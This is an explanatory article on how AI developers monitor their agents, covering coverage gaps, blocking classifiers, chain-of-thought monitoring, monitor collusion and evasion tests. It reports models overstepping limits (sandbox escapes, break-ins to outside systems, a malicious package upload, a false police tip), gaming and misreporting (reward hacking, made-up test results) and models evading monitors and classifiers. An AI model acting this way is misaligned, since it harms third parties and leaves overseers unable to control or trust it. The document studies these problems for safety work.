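A monitor that misses a fifth of attacks can still expose a misaligned agent if the agent attacks repeatedly. With an 80% chance of catching each attempt, and independent errors, it would miss two in a row only 4% of the time. Anthropic argues that an agent that attacked at all would probably do so more than once, and supports this with a calculation. Suppose the agent has n good opportunities and attacks on each with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is:

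P(exactly one) = n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The probability of attacking exactly once is highest when p = 1/n, and for large n it is then about 37%. So even an agent that chose this optimal rate would fail to attack exactly once about 63% of the time.

The agent attacks at least once in 63% of cases and never attacks in the other 37%. It attacks twice or more in only 26%. Catching it depends on how often an agent that attacks once will attack again, which is 26 out of 63, or about 42%. The table shows how this share changes with the average number of attacks.

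| Average number of attacks | Chance of at least one | Chance of a second, given a first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% |
| 3 | 95% | 84% |

The argument therefore works well for an agent that attacks often and badly for one that attacks rarely. A rare attacker is less likely to do harm, but if it does, the monitor will probably get only one chance to catch it.

Repeated chances to catch misconduct help only if the damage is reversible. Anthropic says that after-the-fact monitoring is unsuitable for irreversible actions, and relies on security controls and blocking for those.

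### Changes by August 2026

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to a commentary on it, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the prompt-and-output monitor had moved to the newer Claude Opus 4.8, while the output-only monitor still ran on Opus 4.6. Sampling rates had not changed since April, and researchers were still reading about 50 runs a week. Roughly half of the tokens from agent software reached the prompt-and-output monitor at some point.

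Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The main reason was a UK AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents behind the change all happened in traffic that the monitor samples at 0.2%. At that rate, the monitor has only about a one-in-three chance of reading any part of a 200-action run.

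By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents running on its leading models. Wider coverage produces more flags, so if the researchers keep reading 50 runs a week, the second stage will have to discard a larger share of those flags. Its recall, which hasn't been tested, will then matter more.

### Blocking an action before it takes effect

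After the incidents of July and August 2026, Anthropic began running its cybersecurity evaluations with the blocking classifier mentioned earlier. The classifier looks for a model that aggressively probes the edges of its test environment, tries to leave it, or unexpectedly gains internet access. When it detects one of these, it stops the tool call and ends the task.

These are much more concrete targets than intentional misalignment. Whether a model reached the internet is a matter of fact, so a red team can tell when the classifier has failed. "Aggressive" probing is vaguer, but a false alarm in an evaluation usually requires at most rerunning the task, so a low threshold for flagging is reasonable.

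Using such a classifier during training requires more care because it can reward evasion. If every flag ends the task and removes the model's reward, the model can do better either by staying inside the environment or by leaving it in ways the classifier doesn't detect. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a version of the classifier meant to avoid this problem. Most training has resumed, but some environments still need human review or an updated classifier.

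Anthropic also used automated monitors to search the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in, to reach outside systems, but it did find models taking advantage of misconfigured sandboxes.

Anthropic now recommends that outside organizations testing its models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are allowed. The monitor should receive the same information, so that it has a list of rules for that exercise, which it would otherwise lack. The rules should be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims about the environment, which can turn out to be false. In the July incidents, the models had been told that they had no internet access when they did.

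Some commercial products already include blocking monitors. In Claude Code's auto mode and a similar feature of OpenAI's Codex, a separate model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic reports that auto mode stops roughly 83% of overeager actions before they run. If an agent attempted three such actions in one run, and the monitor's errors were independent, auto mode would stop all three only about 57% of the time.

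False alarms are more disruptive when a monitor blocks actions than when it reviews them afterward. Ferrao and Kumar point out that a blocked agent has to find another approach, and that after repeated blocks it stops and waits for the user, who may be away. With a false-positive rate of 0.3% per action, an agent taking 200 harmless actions would be wrongly blocked 0.6 times on average. Each check also delays the agent. The smaller Gleipnir needs about 48 milliseconds for a typical run, which few users would notice, but a monitor that reasons first takes much longer.

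An agent may also treat a block as one more obstacle to get around. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could bypass earlier versions of the company's internal sandboxes or blocking classifiers, although it did so to carry out harmless actions. Anthropic had not tested the current versions against the kinds of sabotage that worry it most. It expects them to make such sabotage only slightly less likely to succeed.

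### How OpenAI watches its coding agents

OpenAI covers more of its traffic than Anthropic does. It reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most capable model. The remaining 0.1% came mostly from employees' unusual or local setups. The monitor receives all of the agent's inputs and actions, including its chain of thought, and people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

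In five months the system processed tens of millions of runs. IT Brief Australia reported that none triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and many of those came from OpenAI staff testing the system.

Most of the misconduct OpenAI found came from excessive zeal, as at Anthropic. Agents disguised commands so that monitors would not recognize them, used other copies of themselves to get around a restriction, and tried to upload files to the public internet. In the strangest case, an automated script asked an agent for the time hundreds of times in a row. The agent eventually began replying with instructions, apparently meant for whatever was asking, that would have deleted files. OpenAI's researchers attributed this to confusion, but some readers thought the agent was trying to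 make the questions stop.

Such broad coverage takes a lot of computation. According to Ferrao and Kumar, OpenAI puts the overhead of its monitoring at roughly 20% of the computation it monitors, close to the 23.7% overhead of the 2025 constitutional classifiers. A company may accept this overhead more easily for its own agents, which can reach its code and computing clusters, than for millions of users asking everyday questions.

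Reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic have about the same number of cases to read. OpenAI's thousand alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, compared with 50 runs a week at Anthropic. OpenAI's monitor covers far more of the traffic, but at both companies an automated system selects the few dozen cases that people review each week.

OpenAI's evidence of recall is weaker than Anthropic's. Its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, as well as others they had missed. But employees report what they happen to notice, so those are likely to be the easy cases. Anthropic's results look worse partly because the company ran harder tests and published the failures. OpenAI argues that an agent would first have to plan a way past the monitor, and that its readable reasoning would reveal the plan. OpenAI also has older models check the same runs, in case the newest model would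 not flag its own misconduct.

The absence of top-severity alerts is good news, but how good depends on that recall. If the system checked 30 million runs and would have caught every case of scheming, the absence of alerts means the true rate is very probably below one in 10 million. If it would have caught only one case in ten, the rate could be as high as one in a million, and about 30 scheming runs could have gone undetected.

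## Traffic that no monitor sees

The recall figures in earlier sections apply only to traffic that a monitor reads. Over everything a model does, recall is lower:

Real recall = r · c

- r is the monitor's recall on the traffic it reads.
- c is the share of harmful traffic that it reads.

Suppose people make 1,000 harmful requests a month, 900 of them through routes that a monitor watches. If the monitor catches 95% of those 900, it catches 855, so its real recall is 85.5%. Training it to catch 99% would raise real recall to 89.1%. Keeping the catch rate at 95% but extending the monitor to half of the unwatched requests would raise real recall to just over 90%.

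A monitor can read a much smaller share of harmful traffic than of all traffic. Suppose 1% of traffic goes unmonitored, but half of the harmful requests come through that 1% because people with bad intentions have found it. A provider that measures 95% recall in its tests and 99% coverage of its traffic would then catch only 47.5% of harmful requests.

Nobody can measure c directly, because that would require knowing how much harm the unread traffic contains. A provider can only look for gaps. Most of the public evidence about them comes from Anthropic, which has published several of its own. In August 2026, The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable.

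### Contractors with the filters off

Anthropic uses outside contractors to talk to its models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic, which came to about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

The cause was a single setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging. If logging had stayed on, reviewers could at least have found dangerous requests afterward without going back to the raw transcripts, which Anthropic still had.

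The contractors had unfiltered access, but the vendors who supplied them did the vetting, which makes that access harder to justify than if Anthropic had vetted them itself. Anthropic found that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the weapon-makers it worries about. It concedes in a footnote that such a person could probably have been hired, for example as a red-teamer.

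The Next Web does not report how Anthropic discovered the gap. Once it had, the company ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message the contractors had sent, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Origin of the transcript | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None reported |
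| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had either good or bad purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is more reassuring about ordinary contractors than about red-teamers. Anthropic thought a weapon-maker might seek access through a red-teaming job, where their questions would have looked like part of the exercise. Nothing was found in 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, but up to about 30 of the rest could still be bad. The review also depends on Sonnet 5's recall, for which The Next Web gives no figure.

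Anthropic did not consider the contractor platforms in its first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that there were more likely to be "other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic learned of another problem on the same platforms in April 2026, from an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used the key for unassigned work. This route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, so nearly all of the delay was in detecting it.

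### Agents that left no logs

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which disclosed the contractor gap, also describes a case inside the company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. The agents left no logs for the monitors to read, and Anthropic noticed only after one agent deleted many jobs.

In the Mythos Preview deletions described earlier, the monitor flagged the exchanges but a filter dropped them, so Anthropic could fix the problem by improving the filter, which would not help when there is no record of the traffic. People also noticed this gap only because missing jobs are hard to overlook, and an agent that had quietly copied files might have kept running.

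Two later changes address this kind of gap. In August, Anthropic said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. By October, it was moving its internal agents onto centrally managed infrastructure, where agents are less likely to run unnoticed.

### Evaluations on the open internet

Anthropic says its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. The incidents it disclosed in July 2026 happened in exercises run with a testing partner, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies as Irregular. Claude had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The exercises had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without their cybersecurity classifiers.

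In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing. To publish quickly, Anthropic used an AI agent to search its records. The search found about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and three incidents. Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic to ask whether it could affirm that there were no others.

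The search missed at least one incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. They contained a fourth incident, unnoticed for about seven months, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026.

The company then searched far more widely, in two stages:

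1. A first scan covered about 481 million transcripts, including many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of agents started by other agents. It looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses.
2. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the first scan picked out.

The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe. Finding all four is some evidence that it works, but with so few cases, its true recall could be as low as about 40%. Anthropic also already knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search. Like any cascade, the search could not catch anything its first stage cleared.

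These incidents show how much coverage matters, because suitable monitors already existed but were not covering this traffic. In the formula, r was high but c was zero. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three original incidents and found that the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

But switching on a monitor would not necessarily have caught the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic also tried new after-the-fact monitors that read the chain of thought, and they would have missed it. The model kept reasoning that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

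Anthropic argues in its risk report that its automated monitoring would probably reveal a model that was behaving very badly. Mowshowitz uses the incidents to question this, pointing out that Anthropic missed these break-ins until another company's problems prompted it to look. His objection is fair for monitoring that mostly sampled evaluations, but weaker for the blocking monitor Anthropic has since added, which reliably caught these behaviors in the company's tests.

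Anthropic now asks partners to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to have the model try to escape from it under supervision first. It also asks them to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout, and to end any run that goes outside the agreed limits.

An outside tester may also want the model to have internet access. This access was deliberate in UK AISI's test of Mythos 5, mentioned earlier. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Sealing the environment doesn't help when internet access is part of the test, so the monitor has to recognize which uses are not allowed.

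### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's wide search ruled out only further incidents as severe as those it had already seen. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described milder cases, such as models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and bypassing a fee to access data.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form, claiming to have seen someone near the scene. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on September 28, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

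The instructions prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor that only compared the model's actions with its instructions might therefore have flagged nothing.

Nobody at the receiving end noticed the tip either. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

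Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It has also built tools that, in testing, blocked every case in the October report. The tools needed to pass that test, but it was an easy one because the company already knew about the cases. Cutting off the internet is the stronger protection for now because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting what a model will do, but it rules out any evaluation that needs the live web.

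### Customers who keep their own data

Other gaps exist because customers want them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often insist on zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no prompts or answers to search for misuse later.

The 30-day storage rule that Anthropic introduced in June 2026 mainly affected these customers, because the company already stored consumer conversations. Many businesses in regulated industries found it difficult to use the models under this rule. Anthropic then developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, and the system entered public beta in November. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy, which also lets customers store the data themselves.

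Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes how the system works:

1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copies after the transfer.
2. Automated monitors read the stored traffic and look for patterns across many requests. They look for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, for stolen credentials, and for agents that go beyond what their users intended.
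3. When the monitors find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers.
4. The customer's security team collects the alert, looks up the conversations and decides what to do.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitors itself, so the data never leaves its systems. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations.

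This arrangement works well when an honest company has a dishonest employee, a stolen key or a misbehaving agent. The company wants to know about the problem, and its staff can often judge better than Anthropic's whether the work was authorized.

Sending alerts to the customer is a much weaker safeguard when the customer is the one misusing the model, and no one at Anthropic can read the conversations to check. Classifiers can still block individual requests, but to prevent misuse spread over many requests, Anthropic has to rely heavily on choosing trustworthy customers.

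Separate storage also makes it harder to follow an attacker from one customer to another. The hacktivist described earlier, who switched between stolen keys, would leave part of the trail in each company's cloud. One company's transcripts might contain too little evidence to trigger an alert, and no investigator at Anthropic could compare them with the others.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic also cannot use the conversations to train its classifiers, and its staff cannot check whether an alert was right. Unless customers report back, the company will struggle to know how many false alarms the system raises, let alone how much it misses.

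Until the system launched, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention. It accepted weaker monitoring of these customers, whom it considered low-risk, so that they could keep using its best models.

### Models that other people run

A developer cannot monitor an open-weight model that other people run on their own machines, because the developer never receives the prompts or answers. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, but whoever runs the model can leave the classifier out. For the developer, c is zero on all such use, however good the monitor is.

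A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its customers for misuse, but it can't monitor someone with enough hardware to run the model privately. The model's refusal training remains in the weights, but the person running it can remove that training by training the model further. The developer's main chance to prevent misuse is therefore before release, when it decides what the model learns and whether to publish the weights.

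Monitoring also misses any use of stolen weights, so a provider that monitors all of its own traffic still has to keep the model from being stolen.

### Looking for gaps before an accident reveals them

Luck played a large part in uncovering these gaps. Anthropic found some because of a rival's disclosure, an outside tip, a batch of deleted jobs and a request for transcripts. A provider can look for gaps more systematically, and most of the checks take much less work than training a better classifier.

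A provider can test for missing coverage by regularly sending, through every route to the model, a prompt that the monitor should certainly flag, then confirming that the system blocks it, records it and alerts a reviewer. The prompt should be an easy one, because the test is meant to show whether the monitor is connected, not how well it handles hard cases. If a working monitor misses such a prompt 1% of the time, it will miss two in a row by chance only once in 10,000 pairs of tests. On the contractor platforms, a daily test would probably have exposed the gap within two days instead of eleven months.

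The provider should also plant cases it expects to be difficult, such as misconduct buried in a long run. These cases measure r, and the provider should count them separately. Otherwise, a drop in the overall score could mean either that the monitor has become worse or that someone has switched it off.

A second check is an alarm for missing logs, which compares the number of exchanges a model's servers have handled with the number the monitoring system has scored. If the numbers differ by more than a small margin, someone should investigate. The contractor platforms handled roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, so the difference would have been obvious.

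A sudden absence of flags is also suspicious. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's 2026 cascade, 400,000 exchanges a day would produce about 200 flags. Contractors' conversations differ from ordinary traffic, but even at a tenth of that rate, a day without flags would be extremely unlikely. An alarm for missing flags must not depend on the setting that turns off the monitor. Blocking and logging should also have separate switches, because red-teamers and evaluators often need blocking turned off but rarely need logging turned off.

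Neither check helps with a route that nobody has thought of, so the provider also needs an inventory of every way to reach the model. It should cover products, cloud partners, contractor platforms, outside testers, internal tools and individual employees' scripts. For each route, the provider should record who is responsible, which monitors run, when someone last tested them and where the logs go. Any exemption from monitoring should expire, so that one meant for a short internal test does not last a year.

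People who list the routes to a model from memory forget some, as Anthropic did with its contractor platforms in February. It is better to start with the computing hardware, because every exchange with a model the provider hosts runs on some chip. The provider can trace each chip's work back to a listed route and investigate any work it can't match. It can also configure its servers to refuse requests from unlisted routes. This would annoy employees when a new tool fails to connect, but they would notice the failure at once, whereas a working tool can go unmonitored for months without anyone noticing.

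## Whether monitors keep pace with more capable models

Even a monitor that reads all of a model's traffic must be capable enough to interpret it. Each time the guarded model improves, the provider can keep an older, weaker model as the monitor, use one that is about as capable, or have the guarded model monitor itself.

### An older model as the monitor

The main reason to use a weaker monitor is that the provider has better grounds to trust it. Anthropic thinks a model no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6 would be very unlikely to hide bad intentions for months without slipping up. Months of use without such a slip are therefore decent evidence that Opus 4.6 is safe as a monitor. In April 2026, the company was using it to monitor the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

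A weaker monitor can work because detecting harm is often easier than causing it. Breaking into a server may take rare skill, but a much weaker model reading the log can detect that something is wrong if the agent then copies files unrelated to its task. This advantage disappears when the harm is hard to recognize. A monitor can detect a subtle flaw planted in encryption code only if it can analyze the code almost as well as the model that wrote it.

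Anthropic met this problem in the environments where it trains models to operate a computer through its screen. It had older models look for ways to cheat in these environments before using them, but those models weren't capable enough to find some of the tricks that newer ones discovered. Anthropic also hadn't rechecked old environments after improving its methods. When it audited them all during the training of Claude Mythos 5.1, it found that about half either rewarded cheating or made it possible. It has since found that weaker models discover more of the tricks when given much more computing time and better instructions, so a provider can partly make up for a gap in ability by spending more on computing.

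*A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026), from the AI safety lab Apollo Research, proposes research into how to turn $10 million to $100 million of computing into very good monitors for coding agents. In the lab's early experiments, combining the verdicts of several monitors clearly helped, and so did fine-tuning. More elaborate designs, such as a monitor that investigates with tools or two monitors that argue before a judge, have not yet beaten simply combining verdicts.

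Apollo also wants to train monitors against automated attackers over many rounds. It expects the monitors to have the advantage because they improve every round, while the models they will watch in real use never practice against them.

### How often a stronger agent gets through

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 give some idea of how a gap in ability between a model and its monitor affects detection. The company gave several Claude models an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and told them to finish both without raising suspicion. Claude Opus 4.8 monitored every model, reading each whole run and reasoning about it before giving a verdict. An automated search looked for the instructions that made each model hardest to catch. The table shows how often Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected on two benchmarks.

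| Benchmark | Condition | Completed undetected |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Monitor can read the agent's reasoning | 16–17% |
| SHADE-Arena | Reasoning hidden from the monitor | About 25% |
| LinuxArena | Agent uses extended reasoning | About 13% |
| LinuxArena | Extended reasoning switched off | About 22% |

Mythos 5.1's rates on LinuxArena, which is closer to Anthropic's real working conditions, were the highest of any Claude model released by then. But on SHADE-Arena, Mythos 5.1 only matched the older Mythos Preview when the monitor could read its reasoning, and did slightly worse when the monitor could not.

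The rates also depend on two abilities, because an agent has to both finish the side task and avoid detection. With extended reasoning off, Mythos 5.1 completed the LinuxArena side tasks in about half of its attempts, so the monitor missed roughly 44% of the completed ones. An agent that finished more tasks would have a higher rate even if the monitor caught the same share of them. The results show that a strong agent can often get past an older monitor under unfavorable conditions, but they don't show how much of its success comes from the gap in capability between the two. Measuring that would require testing monitors of different strengths on the same runs.

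The agents had also received instructions to misbehave, chosen to make them as stealthy as possible, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use. Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal traffic caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers.

### An equally strong monitor, or the same one

A monitor as capable as the agent can follow everything the agent does. Capability clearly helps in detecting misuse, where the recall of self-assessment rose steeply with model size. But an equally capable monitor may share the agent's mistakes, because models with similar training tend to make similar ones. For example, the after-the-fact monitors accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that its targets were simulated.

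Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of misalignment that affect whether it is dangerous to use the same model as agent and monitor. A model with context-dependent misalignment behaves badly only in certain situations. If two copies of it, one acting as agent and one as monitor, each go wrong independently in one situation in 1,000, both fail in only one in a million. A coherently misaligned model has the same bad goal in nearly every situation, so the monitor may fail whenever the agent attacks.

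The two copies could cooperate without exchanging messages. A monitor that recognized the agent as a copy of itself, and shared its goal, could give it a low score. Anthropic looked for signs of this in April 2026, because Claude models had done much of the grading and monitoring during Mythos Preview's training and testing.

Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose a substantial minority of these at random or by methods such as keyword search, so a colluding monitor could not have hidden those by giving them low scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering.

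Anthropic also built scenarios that might tempt a misaligned monitor to overlook bad behavior by another copy of itself. None of the monitors did anything concerning, but this is weak evidence. Anthropic ran only a few small investigations, and it used a model to write the scenarios, which it thought were probably not very realistic. Even if it had run 20 tests and found no collusion, the true rate could still have been as high as about 14%. Another Claude model, Opus 4.6, did most of the grading, so the check partly relied on trusting one Claude model to judge another, which is the kind of trust it was meant to test.

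In September, Mythos 5.1 showed a milder bias, grading transcripts slightly more leniently when Anthropic told it that Claude had written them. It was the first model since Opus 4.7 to do so. A provider can reduce this bias by removing the author's name, though a model might still recognize its own style.

Using another developer's model as the monitor would be a stronger precaution, because it should share fewer of the monitored model's mistakes and goals. But the provider would have to send its most sensitive internal traffic to a competitor, or settle for a model with published weights that it can run itself.

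### What written reasoning gives away

Anthropic and OpenAI both let their internal monitors read the agent's chain of thought. In the SHADE-Arena test above, this access caught about a third of the attempts that would otherwise have gone undetected. The benefit might be larger with agents that reason at length, since Mythos 5.1 wrote very little reasoning under the instructions that made it stealthiest.

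Anthropic relies on the claim that a model has to write its steps down when a problem takes many of them, because it can do only so much thinking in the computation behind a single token. Misconduct that takes careful planning should therefore leave a readable trace. Anthropic does not assume that the written reasoning is complete, and it cites research by Turpin, Chen and their colleagues in which models left out important, unflattering information.

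Several findings about Mythos Preview support this claim:

- The model did better on difficult software and mathematics problems when it could reason in writing.
- It solved mathematics problems just as well when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was not hiding useful information in the exact wording.
- Meaningless filler, such as a string of numbers, helped it only a little, and only with work in which no step depends on the one before.

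The later results for Mythos 5.1 weaken the argument. In Anthropic's SHADE-Arena tests, the model succeeded at the harmful side tasks about as often with extended reasoning off as with it set to the maximum. If a model can do the harm without writing out a plan, a monitor has no plan to read. However, the prompt gave these agents their secret goal, and a model with a goal of its own would also have to decide what to do and when, which might take more reasoning.

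Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic had several models answer difficult exam questions while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. Mythos 5.1 did this more reliably than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Calling it weak seems right, because avoiding a word on request is much easier than concealing a plan.

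Reading a model's activations may reveal some of what its text omits. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in words. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reported results from tests it had never run, and the tool's description indicated that the model knew it was making them up. But Anthropic applied the tool to transcripts that its behavioral monitoring had already flagged, so this does not show that the tool could find misconduct the other monitors miss.

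### What models learn under monitoring

Penalizing a model during training when a monitor flags it can reward evasion. The number of flags falls whether the model behaves better or hides its misconduct, so the developer cannot tell from that number which happened.

Mythos Preview was a mild example of a model learning to tailor its output to whoever checks it. In February 2026, partway through the model's training, Anthropic noticed that it was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the training environments.

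Anthropic also tested how well a model can evade a monitor by adapting to it. It took examples of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less noticeable. A single rewrite lowered detection by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still flagged every hack often enough for Anthropic to treat it as a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level.

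Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically hard because the company does not train its models against its monitors. Training against a monitor does not let a model read the monitor's reasoning, but it can involve far more than 50 attempts. The experiment is therefore a good reason to keep monitors out of the training reward.

Even when monitors are not used directly in training, they influence it, because developers change the training when a monitor finds something. Anthropic tries to limit this by keeping its main monitors separate from training. It recreates a problem in a small test, uses that test to develop a fix, and trains on a third set of data. When it added training environments to discourage Mythos Preview from exceeding its permissions, it gave no reward for completing the task, so exceeding them secretly would have gained the model nothing.

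Mowshowitz argues that using monitoring results for anything except a last-resort alarm will still select for models that conceal misconduct. Suppose developers try ten fixes, of which six remove the misconduct, two hide it and two do nothing. The monitor stops flagging misconduct after eight of the fixes, including the two that only hid it. Separate monitors make this less likely, because a fix that hides misconduct also has to get past a monitor that nobody used to develop it. The risk remains because developers are still more likely to release a model that passes. But never acting on what a monitor finds would be worse, because it would leave known misconduct in place.

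### Reasoning that reached the grader by accident

Anthropic also tries to keep the chain of thought itself out of the reward, so that training doesn't encourage models to make their reasoning look good. Software errors repeatedly exposed the reasoning to the programs that calculate rewards. For Mythos Preview, this happened in office tasks, tasks done through a computer's screen, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The table shows the estimates in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as Mowshowitz quotes them.

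| Model | Share of training episodes affected |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

In April, Anthropic had put the figure for Mythos Preview at about 8%. The company has more than once believed it had closed almost all of these leaks, then found others. In the same month, it stopped changing its training environments for about four weeks and rebuilt the software, partly to prevent more leaks.

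According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes the leaks made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, although it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. The model with the most exposure was also among the best at controlling its reasoning, which fits this explanation. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than earlier models, which could have had the same effect.

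Fixing the software may not undo the damage, because Anthropic starts training new models partly on transcripts from older ones, including their reasoning. A habit of writing guarded reasoning could therefore pass from one generation to the next. Nobody has shown how much of this habit survives later training, so Mowshowitz's conclusion that the leaks have permanently made Claude's chain of thought less reliable goes beyond the evidence.

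### Correct flags that people dismissed

Better monitors help only if people act on what they flag. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, and a person then had to review each flag. Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long.

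If a monitor catches 90% of flawed environments and reviewers uphold 80% of its correct flags, the company fixes 72% of the flawed environments. A monitor that caught 99% would raise that to 79%. Keeping the original monitor but getting reviewers to uphold 95% of its correct flags would raise it to 86%.

Anthropic does not explain why the reviewers were wrong, but reviewers who have seen many false alarms have some reason to expect another. Their judgments also get harder as models improve, because they must judge behavior that may be ambiguous even to a strong monitor. In tasks done through a computer's screen, for example, it is often unclear whether an unexpected shortcut counts as cheating. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag, which should lead reviewers to dismiss fewer correct flags but will also take more of their time.

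### Catching a misaligned model at least once

Anthropic does not claim that its monitors catch every harmful act. Its August risk report argues that a model which misbehaved repeatedly inside the company would give itself away at some point. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* breaks the argument, which covers harm that people can still reverse, into four steps:

1. A model that does something harmful will probably try more than once.
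2. Many of the attempts will happen where a monitor is running.
3. The monitors will probably detect at least one of them.
4. Anthropic will then probably be able to limit the harm.

All four steps depend on the assumption that current models are bad at acting covertly. Some evidence supports this. When Anthropic told models to take a harmless action 1% of the time, Mythos 5.1 never took it in 4,000 tries unless the prompt supplied randomness or a way to generate it. A model that cannot control how often it acts would struggle to attack just once in a long deployment.

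However, the evidence comes from tests, and Mowshowitz points out that a model with strong covert abilities might recognize a test and hide those abilities. The first step is also weak for an agent that rarely attacks, as the earlier calculation showed.

The third step looks strong if each attempt gives the monitor a fresh chance, because independent misses rarely come in long runs. Suppose instead that the monitor cannot recognize certain methods at all, and that an agent keeps using the method it started with:

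P(never caught) = s + (1 − s) · mⁿ

- s is the chance that the agent's method is one the monitor cannot recognize.
- m is the chance that the monitor misses a single attempt that uses any other method.
- n is the number of attempts.

The table compares three monitors that each miss 20% of single attempts. m is 20% for the first, 15.8% for the second and 5.9% for the third.

| Attempts | No blind spot | Blind to 5% of methods | Blind to 15% of methods |
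|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

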